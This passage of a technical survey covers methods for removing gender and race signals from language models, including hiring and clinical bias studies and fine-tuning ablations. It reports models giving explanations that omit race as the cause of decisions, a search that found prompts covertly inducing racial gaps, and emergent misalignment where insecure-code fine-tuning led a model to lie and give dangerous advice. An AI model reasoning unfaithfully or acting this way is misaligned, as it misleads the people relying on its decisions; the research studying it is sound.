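SCR can still detect an SAE that doesn't work at all. Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma SAE's features so that each feature activated on the right texts but wrote the wrong direction. Its SCR score dropped from 0.208 to −0.002. Accuracy on a common alternative, which tests how well a few features predict a label, barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857. That test depends only on when features activate, while an edit also depends on the directions they write.

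Chanin's training experiments cover only one language model, and the synthetic data may differ from real activations in ways that matter. The audit is still strong evidence against treating small differences in SCR or TPP as differences in quality.

### Linear concept erasure

If the user has labels for gender, there is a more direct way to remove it. *Linear concept erasure* changes activations so that no linear probe can recover an attribute from them. The standard method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations for women's and men's biographies, $\mu$ the overall average, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. For an attribute with two values, LEACE replaces $x$ with

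$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\,\delta$$

If the average activations for women and men differ in only one neuron, and that neuron is uncorrelated with the rest, the formula sets it to its overall average and leaves the others unchanged. In general, the formula makes the two groups' averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The next section uses a closely related method, affine concept editing, for race and gender.

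LEACE acts on the whole activation, including the SAE error and any features nobody could interpret, both of which SHIFT leaves in place. But like a gender probe, LEACE can't be fitted on the ambiguous set, because removing gender there would also remove profession. The user would need gender labels from other data, such as biographies from many professions.

The guarantee also covers only linear probes and only the data used to calculate the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested LEACE on numerical representations of face images from four models, using 85 pairs of attributes. It measured how well a classifier could still rank images by the erased attribute, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to calculate the edit. On new images, the linear probe scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and a small neural network scored between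 0.863 and 0.903.

This hidden information may not affect a linear classifier much if the classifier is applied directly to the erased activations. But if the edit is made in an early layer, the model's later layers could recover the attribute because they are nonlinear. Ablating SAE features in an early layer carries the same risk if gender information remains in other features or in the SAE's reconstruction errors.

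Stronger forms of erasure also have drawbacks. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that LEACE reliably made features harder for a network to learn, while all the quadratic methods it tested could backfire. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) removed gender almost completely from word vectors, but gender became harder to recover only as the method kept fewer dimensions, which can also remove useful information.

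### Ordinary probes and other baselines

Many of the negative results for SAEs concern detecting a known concept, not removing an unknown one. According to Chanin's summary of work from 2025, probes limited to a few SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the original activations. This held when training data was scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. SAEs also did worse than simple prompting at steering a model's output.

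How researchers build the baseline can change the result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a case where SAE features combined over many tokens seemed to outperform ordinary probes. The advantage shrank when the ordinary probes could also combine information from many tokens.

A stricter test compares a trained SAE with one that has random features, to check whether training matters at all. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, on probing with a few features and on editing a model's behaviour. An experiment that tests only a trained SAE therefore can't show that training helped. Chanin's own random SAE, which had about as many active features as the trained one, did fail on SCR, so whether training matters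 depends on the task and on how the baseline is built.

Yin and colleagues used the biographies to compare SHIFT with a probe that directly uses a small number of SAE features, after the irrelevant ones are set to zero. The probe requires no circuit and no estimates of indirect effects.

| Model | Few-feature probe: profession | Few-feature probe: worst group | Retrained SHIFT: profession | Retrained SHIFT: worst group |
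|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 84.0 | 70.0 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.5 | 87.5 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 90.3 |

SHIFT's lead in profession accuracy shrinks from 9.1 points on the smallest model to 1.0 on the largest. On the largest model, the simpler probe does slightly better on the worst group. The concept bottleneck from the previous section follows the same trend. Larger models may represent professions clearly enough that almost any reasonable method works.

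Probes are less reliable as a guide to which features to ablate. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effects of setting single features to zero with scores from a probe that used only the last token of each text. Among 548 cases where ablation had a noticeable estimated effect, 213 involved features that were never active on that token, so the probe missed them. Averaging over all tokens, as in the biography experiments, avoids this error, but a probe still doesn't account for what later layers do with a feature.

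*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that SAE features allow more selective removal of a concept than individual neurons do. It also tested a method that suppresses only the part of a feature's activation range most specific to the concept, instead of setting the feature to zero. On all but one dataset, this method did the least damage to the model's ability to predict text. These results support the original finding that neurons are a poor basis for the gender edit, but they do not show that SAEs work better than erasure or word deletion.

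The case for SAEs is therefore strongest when the user has no labels for the unwanted signal, cannot describe it as a list of words, and does not know what it is. In the biography task, the user has no labels but knows what the signal is and can list words for it.

### A checklist for judging an edit

The following checks apply to any method for removing an unwanted signal, whether or not it uses SAEs.

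1. Measure accuracy separately for each combination of the intended and unwanted signals, such as male nurses and female professors. Use examples that played no part in choosing the features, the number to ablate or the layer. Small groups give imprecise results. With 400 biographies in a group and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about three points either way, as large as the gap between retrained SHIFT and balanced training in Pythia.

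2. Look for indirect cues. Delete pronouns, titles and first names from the test texts and check whether the classifier still treats men and women differently. Then train new probes to predict gender from the edited activations, including at least one nonlinear probe, and score them on new data. If gender is still recoverable, retraining could bring the bias back.

3. Compare the edit with simple alternatives: deleting words, a concept bottleneck, and LEACE if suitable labels exist. For SAE edits, also ablate the same number of randomly chosen features that are active on these texts and have large effects. Give every method the same labels and the same freedom to choose a layer, and retrain the final classifier for all of them or none. Otherwise the comparison may only show which method had more help.

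4. Repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and report the spread. Changing the seed of the probe is cheap, but the SAE matters too. Chanin cites evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features, so an inspector could see a substantially different list each time.

5. Test for damage to other abilities. *MANCE* (2026), a study of concept erasure, pairs each attribute to be removed with one to be preserved, such as gender with profession. For images, it deliberately includes pairs that are strongly correlated, where damage is most likely. If the edited activations also feed a general language model, measure its next-word loss and its performance on unrelated tasks, along with tasks that legitimately need the removed information, such as working out whom "she" refers to.

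## Race and gender in hiring and clinical decisions

The biography classifier had a single task, and its answers for male nurses and female professors showed directly what it relied on. Language models that screen job applicants or read patient notes are harder to correct. They make the decision themselves, so there is no separate probe to retrain after an edit. They may also need demographic information for other work, such as recognising a disease that is more common in one population. Researchers test whether race or gender affects a model's decisions by comparing its answers to pairs of texts that differ only in that attribute.

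### Hiring gaps in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models 111 real résumés from the IT sector and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the names, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

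With nothing else in the prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points, even with the instructions against bias still in place. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed those gaps, but they came back when the models were also told to be highly selective.

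Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description of its culture includes praise for diversity, which could have caused these gaps. Karvonen and Marks deleted all such phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

Newer evidence suggests that the preference comes from post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability. In ten pairs of models from before and after post-training, post-training made the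 race and gender effects about five times as large and more than doubled the disability penalty.

The penalty may come from what the training data covers. In the safety data for Olmo 3, an open model, texts arguing for a group's equal standing were 40% less common for disability than for race. This is only a correlation, because nobody retrained the model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty would disappear.

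### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender as a factor in the model's explanations, even where the gaps were statistically significant, so an employer who read them might not catch such preferences. They searched the reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o review it. They then looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of those explanations mentioned race or gender.

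Arcuschin and colleagues, whose search for unnamed biases was described earlier, tested seven models on the same résumés and found smaller gaps of about 3 to 5 points. This fits the finding that written reasoning reduces the bias. In one of their loan examples, two applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

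One race-related concept appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But some of Grok's answers mentioned an applicant's background only as irrelevant to the loan. Whether an answer mentions race therefore doesn't prove whether race affected the decision.

### Affine concept editing

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. Their method, *affine concept editing*, finds the direction in which activations differ between two groups and moves every activation to a neutral point along that direction.

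The first step is to run the model on labelled texts about each group and average the activations at each layer. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$. Dividing their difference by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each coordinate prevents a few highly variable coordinates from dominating, and rescaling the result to length one gives the direction:

$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma} \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert \tilde{d} \rVert}$$

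The neutral point is halfway between the two groups' averages along this direction:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

When the model later reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Karvonen and Marks compute one direction for race and one for gender, and subtract both corrections at every token and every layer.

Suppose that the average activation is $(5, 3)$ for texts about women and $(2, 1)$ for texts about men, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The difference is $(3, 2)$, dividing by the standard deviations gives $(3, 4)$, and rescaling gives $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The averages have components of 5.4 and 2.0 along $u$, so the neutral value is $b = 3.7$. Now take a résumé with a woman's name that produces the activation $(6, 2)$. Its component along $u$ is $3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2$, which is 1.5 too high, so the edit gives

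$$v' = (6, 2) - 1.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5.1, 0.8)$$

If the same résumé with a man's name produces $(4.2, -0.4)$, its component is 2.2, which is 1.5 too low. The edit adds the same vector it subtracted before, which also gives $(5.1, 0.8)$. Later layers then receive the same activation for both candidates.

Setting the component to zero would also make the two activations equal, but at $(2.88, -2.16)$. Zero is far below the average for either group, so later layers would receive a value that rarely occurs. This may be why zeroing left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in preliminary tests, while using the midpoint did not.

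The match in this example is exact only because the two activations differ only along $u$. Dividing by the standard deviations makes $u$ point in a different direction from the difference between the averages, so the edit does not make the averages equal. In the example, they are $(3.98, 1.64)$ for women and $(3.02, 2.36)$ for men after the edit, and a probe could still tell the groups apart. LEACE, the erasure method from the previous section, makes the averages equal. Affine editing does not guarantee this, and the case for it rests on its measured effect on decisions.

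That effect was large. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to the four open models, since it requires access to activations. The remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including in prompts that combined details about General Motors with the demand for high selectivity. In settings that had shown no bias to begin with, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. The cost in general knowledge, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, depended on the model:

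| Model | Points lost | Score before the edit | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

The labelled texts came from an artificial dataset of decision scenarios, while the tests used real résumés, so the directions were not specific to one style of prompt.

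This method uses no SAE, so its success is not evidence for feature-based editing. Like LEACE, it needs labels for an attribute that someone already suspects the model relies on. It would not have uncovered the disability penalty that Wang and colleagues found, and editing the directions for race and gender may not affect that penalty.

Having labels does bring an advantage. If an SAE splits each activation into features and an error, then the difference between two groups' averages is

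$$r_+ - r_- = \sum_i \big(\bar{f}_{i,+} - \bar{f}_{i,-}\big)\,v_i + \big(\bar{\epsilon}_+ - \bar{\epsilon}_-\big)$$

where the bars mark averages over each group. The sum includes every feature that differs between the groups, however slightly, and the last term includes whatever the SAE failed to capture. A person who picks features from a list would miss most of these small contributions.

### Demographics inferred from other details

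A model that can infer race from the rest of a résumé can still be biased after the names are deleted. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit again reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in most cases.

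A college also indicates prestige and subject strengths, so the gap alone does not prove that the models were responding to race. The edit is better evidence because its race direction came from texts that signalled race in other ways, and the edit would have had little effect if the preference had been about academic standing.

Two projects from 2026 test weaker cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) asks models to guess gender and ethnicity from anonymised résumés, then removes hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages in turn to see which details reveal them. *Beyond the Name* (2026) notes that spoken languages are the strongest known cue and can mask the others, so it lists only English on all 620 versions of its résumés and varies a short section of additional information. Any difference in how a model rates two versions of the same résumé must come from that section.

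*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) compared medical notes that state a patient's race with notes that only hint at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. In Llama-3.1-8B, explicit mentions of Black patients were traced to neurons that promote words such as "African", and indirect ones to neurons that promote "Haiti" and "Caribbean", so ablating only the first group would miss the second. Reversing the sign of the selected neurons and making them five times as strong changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained.

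### A race feature in clinical notes

SAEs have had mixed results with the same problem. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge summaries through the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2. They then trained a sparse probe on SAE features from a middle layer to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other information.

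The strongest feature in each model represented references to African Americans. Given one randomly chosen note from a Black patient and one from a white patient, this feature alone ranked them correctly 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one. In the clinical notes, it also fired on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure during pregnancy). More worryingly, it fired on "incarceration", gunshot wounds, fights with the police and cocaine use.

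Ahsan and Wallace found these associations only because they examined which clinical text activated the features. The public descriptions on Neuronpedia are based on general text and can be misleading for clinical text. For example, a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs was active on text about heart valve replacements.

To test whether the race feature affects decisions, they increased its activation while the model read 500 short accounts of hospital stays:

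$$f_r' = f_r + \alpha f_{\max}$$

Here $f_r$ is the race feature's activation, $f_{\max}$ is the largest activation of any feature at that point, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The models had to state the patient's race and say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The intervention raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and by 80 in the 9B model. The same intervention with features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. The models never gave race as a reason in their explanations, although they had just stated the patient's race as instructed.

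These numbers show that the association exists and can change an answer, but they probably overstate its influence on ordinary notes. Ahsan and Wallace used separate notes to choose $\alpha$, based partly on how many "yes" answers it produced, and steering can push a feature well beyond its usual activation.

Removing the feature helped on a simple task. They asked for invented case descriptions of patients with a given condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. They compared setting the feature to zero with adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes:

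| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The results were much weaker when the model had to read a real case. In one set of tasks, it judged from a patient's note whether the patient was at risk of one of these three conditions. In another, it decided whether to give pain medication in scenarios where every patient should receive it. Ahsan and Wallace inserted the patient's race into the text and measured how much this changed the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". For uterine fibroids, describing the patient as Black instead of white raised this difference by 0.51, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.7. The other shifts were between 0.15 and 0.20 in size. For pain medication, the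 shifts were in opposite directions in the two models, and the 2B model favoured Black patients.

They then widened the edit from one feature to all the race-related features they could find in that layer, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. Setting these to zero narrowed the racial gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, but made no difference in the other three tests. Editing five layers at once was no better. Simply instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but overcorrected in the fifth, on cocaine abuse.

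Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race is concentrated in a few features when the prompt is simple, but spread out and mixed with medical concepts when the model reads a full case. An inspector would then have to decide whether a disease feature also represents race, and removing it could damage the diagnosis. The success of affine editing in hiring fits this explanation, because that method does not depend on a short list of features. But the two studies used different tasks, and the hiring study used mostly larger models, so they do not directly compare the two methods. Nobody has shown that affine editing would work on these clinical tasks.

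### Features chosen by effect or by correlation

Ahsan and Wallace selected features by what they represent. Shan and Mueller compared this approach with selecting features by their effect on the model's answer, to find out whether Gemma-2-9B could lose its stereotypes about professions and still recognise which names are common in which groups.

They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and told it to write a race or gender after each one. For names, they measured accuracy. Professions have no right answer, so for these they measured how far the model's choices were from an even split, using the KL divergence:

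$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is how often the model picks category $c$ for a profession, and $R(c)$ is the reference share. A score of zero means the two match, and higher scores mean more skew. In another task, the model assigned education levels to professions, and the reference was official US statistics instead of an even split.

For each task, they selected 100 features per layer, either by estimated indirect effect on the answer or by correlation with the demographic labels. They then ablated these features and repeated the tests. This let them try features found on the name task on the profession task.

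| Stereotype, and task that supplied the features | Skew before | Skew, chosen by effect | Skew, chosen by correlation | Name accuracy before | Accuracy, by effect | Accuracy, by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, names | 0.910 | 0.599 | 1.125 | 94.9% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Race, professions | 0.910 | 0.700 | 1.011 | 94.9% | 94.3% | 81.1% |
| Gender, names | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.656 | 87.3% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
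| Gender, professions | 0.686 | 0.662 | 0.690 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| Education, professions | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 | – | – | – |

For race, choosing features by effect reduced the skew by up to 34% and lowered accuracy on names by 2 points. Choosing them by correlation increased the skew and, in one case, also lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. The two abilities are therefore at least partly separate in this model. Although the skew for race fell on average, the results varied by job, with skew falling for engineers and developers but rising for janitors and carpenters.

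For gender, the improvement was at most 6%, and the scores for nearly all professions stayed the same, so most of the stereotype remained after the edit.

The ranking of the methods reversed for education. Ablating the features chosen by effect made the model default to "Bachelor" for many professions. Before ablation, it assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's degree 25%, but afterwards it always chose the bachelor's. Some of those features must have helped it tell professions apart. Ablating the features chosen by correlation reduced the skew by 31% without causing this problem.

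The features with the largest effects on race and gender answers responded to dates, numbers, programming syntax and technical language, and did not look demographic. Shan and Mueller think that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. If so, a person following SHIFT would have no obvious reason to connect these features with race.

Alternatively, some of the features may control how the model fills in a list. When Shan and Mueller told the model to write the label before the item instead of after it, every ablation for race increased the skew and lowered accuracy. A feature that encoded a stereotype about engineers should matter in both formats. Some ablations also damaged the text. Removing the gender features chosen by effect on the profession task raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts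 the text, by 70.5%, compared with 3.4% for the race features from the name task.

Results were more encouraging on WinoGender, a test that uses ordinary sentences. The model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, and 240 of the 720 examples go against the gender stereotype for an occupation. Ablating gender features raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6% when the features were chosen by causal effect, and to 78.6% when they were chosen by correlation. Both edits also slightly improved overall accuracy. The two selection methods performed almost equally here, so the advantage of causal selection in the race task may not carry over to other settings.

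### Equal decisions from unequal activations

A model can also pass a test with matched texts while its activations differ by race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Across 1,500 pairs, the model approved 27.27% of applications with names common among white Americans and 27.13% of those with names common among Black Americans. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end.

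Adding 40 times this average difference to the activations in the middle layers turned almost all approvals for applications with white-associated names into denials. Adding it in the other direction for applications with Black-associated names had little effect. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, showed the opposite asymmetry. Adding the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect, so changing the names alone does not explain the result.

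An addition 40 times the natural size is weak evidence about normal use. The experiment with prompts is more relevant to an employer or a bank. In it, another model searched for instructions that would create a racial gap without mentioning race. One prompt it found was an instruction to favour applicants whose presentation, including their name, had the "social credibility" of past borrowers. With that prompt, approval rates on new applications were 37.6% for white-associated names and 10.0% for Black-associated ones. In another run of the search, the best prompt produced a gap of less than 2 percentage points, so the attack does not always succeed.

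Tripathy and Buckmann looked in four layers for SAE features whose activation differed by race after accounting for income, credit score and the other financial details, but the features they found had no racial meaning. Either the information about race is spread over many features, or an SAE with about 16,000 features is too small to have one for it.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction for expertise in Gemma-2-2B by averaging its activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences from novices. White and Black users scored higher on this direction than Hispanic and Asian users who asked the same questions. The reading level of the model's answers barely changed with race or gender.

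Steering Gemma-2-2B along this direction changed its hiring decisions. It accepted 49.6% of candidates without steering, 74.6% when steered towards expertise and 24.8% when steered away from it. The demographic differences mostly shrank once a user stated a relevant profession, although they often grew in Gemma-2-9B. Résumés state a profession, so the differences may matter less in hiring than in a conversation with an anonymous user.

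### When race or gender is relevant

Before making any of these edits, someone must decide where demographic information does not belong. Fuentes and Mueller propose that an attribute is irrelevant to competence if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate of someone's expertise once their profession and education are known. Race, gender and income are irrelevant by this standard, but whether the user is a child is relevant.

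Whether a clinical decision should take race or gender into account depends on the clinical question. Suppose that a condition affects 10% of one group and 5% of another, and that a symptom is nine times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. For a patient with the symptom, the probability of the condition is 50% in the first group and 32% in the second. A doctor estimating that probability has a reason to consider the patient's group, although race may be only a rough substitute for causes that could be measured directly.

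The same information is irrelevant when the task is to judge whether a patient's notes contain evidence of the condition, as it was in Ahsan and Wallace's study, because it does not change the notes. The information is even more clearly irrelevant to decisions about pain medication, since every patient in the scenarios needed the medication.

They therefore reject *demographic parity*, the requirement that a model give positive answers equally often for each group, as a general goal in medicine. It could force a model to ignore real differences in risk. If a condition in their own case descriptions really is more common among Black patients, the right share of Black patients depends on the population that the descriptions are meant to represent, and is not simply the lowest possible.

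Recognising a group can also be useful. Shan and Mueller mention translation and information retrieval, where a model that can no longer identify names from minority groups would serve those groups worse. This favours edits that apply only during a particular decision, such as screening a résumé, over edits that remove the information permanently.

### What equal treatment leaves open

A name-swap test shows whether a model treats two résumés alike when they differ only in the name. Because the rest of the résumé stays the same, the test can't detect a criterion that disadvantages one group because fewer people in that group had the chance to meet it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites evidence of this kind of adverse impact even in hiring tools that never receive protected attributes.

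The test also counts a preference for either group as the same kind of error. According to Wang and colleagues, equally qualified Black candidates received 32% fewer positive responses than white ones in past experiments with human employers. Language models instead favour Black candidates by about 9%. Someone could see the models' preference as a correction for discrimination elsewhere, or as new discrimination against the other candidates. Affine editing moves both groups to the midpoint, which favours equal treatment without justifying it. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean a systematic shift in decisions, and leave others to judge whether a particular shift is unfair.

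Identical treatment may be the wrong standard for disability. Wang and colleagues point out that US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers. A model that ignored a disability could penalise an applicant for a gap in employment that the disability explains.

Testing models one at a time also does not show what happens when many employers use similar ones. Suppose ten models each reject half of all applicants. All ten would reject about one applicant in a thousand if their decisions were independent, but half of all applicants if their decisions were identical, even though each model's rejection rate is the same in both cases.

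*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from different companies before and after post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for the same job. Post-training made the models better at choosing the candidate whose skills and experience fitted the job, and it also made their decisions more alike. The share of candidates whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age.

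Age caused most of that inequality. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than their earlier versions to call back candidates over 45, and this drop appeared in eight of the ten models. An audit limited to race and gender would have missed the drop, as would an edit built from race and gender directions. In the Olmo models, Bone and colleagues traced the change to supervised fine-tuning, which was also the training stage that most improved the selection of qualified candidates.

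## Removing features during fine-tuning and from reward models

SHIFT and affine editing correct a model that has already learned to use an unwanted signal. Developers can also try to stop a model from learning to use it during *fine-tuning*, when they adapt the model to a task by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If they ablate a direction for gender throughout fine-tuning, the model cannot lower its loss by relying on that direction and has to lower it some other way.

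### Ablating a direction during training

The toy biographies from earlier show the difference, with a profession signal of 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and a gender signal of 2 for women and −2 for men. Suppose that a linear classifier starts from zero and trains on the ambiguous set until the nurses score 5:

| Gender signal | Weights on profession and gender | Male nurse's score |
|---|---|---|
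| Left alone | 1, 2 | −3 |
| Removed after training | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Removed during training and afterwards | 5, 0 | 5 |
| Removed during training, then restored | 5, 0 | 5 |

When gender determines most of the score during training, the classifier learns only a small weight on profession. Removing gender after training leaves that weight unchanged, while removing it during training forces the classifier to base its whole score on profession.

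Restoring the gender signal does no harm in the last row because the signal's weight stayed at zero during training. Something similar holds inside a larger network. Let $u$ be a unit vector in the ablated direction. The next layer then receives $x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$. If that layer has weights $W$ and the gradient at its output is $g$, ordinary gradient descent changes $W$ by a multiple of $g\,x'^\top$. Because $x' \cdot u = 0$, this change does not affect $Wu$, the layer's response to the ablated direction.

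This argument applies only to weights that read the ablated activation directly. SHIFT retrains only the probe, but full fine-tuning also updates earlier layers, which can learn to represent gender along a different direction. Any use of gender that the model learned before fine-tuning also returns when the user removes the ablation.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues, a group that included Marks, Karvonen and Nanda, introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT). It works in four steps:

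1. Find candidate directions in the residual stream. One version uses SAE features. The other uses principal components, which are the directions along which a set of activations varies most.
2. Label the candidates and choose those that represent the unwanted concept. This is the same kind of judgement as in SHIFT. It may be harder for principal components, because nothing in their calculation favours directions with a single meaning.
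3. Fine-tune the model while removing the chosen directions from the stream in every forward pass.
4. Lift the ablation and test the model on inputs unlike the training data.

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) report that Casademunt and colleagues used SAE features to suppress unintended results of fine-tuning, including gender bias. Mu and Chen use a similar method on a classifier that predicts from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. The unwanted signals are note templates, separators and standard phrases, which may predict deaths at one hospital but not at another.

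A language model labels each of 8,192 SAE features as clinically relevant or irrelevant, based on the passages that most activate it. Mu and Chen then subtract every irrelevant feature at the SAE's layer, keeping the SAE error as SHIFT does, and train only the later layers. Because the earlier layers are frozen, they cannot learn to encode the same signal in another direction. The ablation stays on when the classifier is in use.

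Mu and Chen remove irrelevant features even if their effects are tiny, because a small dependence on a template could matter more at another hospital. This avoids SHIFT's problem of missing features that fall below its threshold, but a labelling mistake can now remove any clinical feature, including one SHIFT would never have listed. The edited classifiers did better than the same models with ordinary fine-tuning. That result comes from a single hospital database, so it does not show that the edit helps at hospitals with different templates.

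### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Researchers often test these methods on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original finding by Betley and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

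The problem resembles the ambiguous set because every training example fits both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (act maliciously). When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as teaching material, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. In these tests, the model should learn to write insecure code without learning to act maliciously, so a high rate of insecure code counts as success.

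Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. They asked the model eight general questions 100 times each and measured how often it wrote vulnerable code on 1,000 new prompts. Before fine-tuning, it did so 39.9% of the time.

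| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes over the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The CAFT scores appear to come from the original experiments, not new runs, so small differences may not mean much. Still, ablating principal components cut misalignment by seven-eighths, while ablating readable SAE features cut it by only two-fifths, perhaps because the chosen features covered only part of what the model had learned.

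The misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues included them, the rate after ordinary fine-tuning rose from 4.0% to 59.1%, while the rate with GRASP stayed at zero.

GRASP blocks a pattern of weight changes instead of a direction in the activations. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix. The pattern consists of a direction $v$ that the change reads from and a direction $u$ that it writes to. GRASP then discards this model and fine-tunes the original again, removing the pattern from every gradient $G$:

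$$G' = G - (u^\top G\,v)\,u v^\top$$

The model keeps what it already knew about the concept but cannot strengthen this link. Nobody has to label the concept, which would be useful for an unknown bias. However, the method assumes that the unwanted signal is the strongest pattern and that the task is varied enough to spread over many weaker ones. Telling nurses from professors may be too simple a task to meet the second assumption.

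### During training or afterwards?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also used directions found this way to compare ablating them during fine-tuning with ablating them afterwards. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on subtly wrong medical advice. The adherence score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely the model's answers to new medical questions follow the training data.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Adherence |
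|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Directions ablated during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Directions ablated afterwards | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

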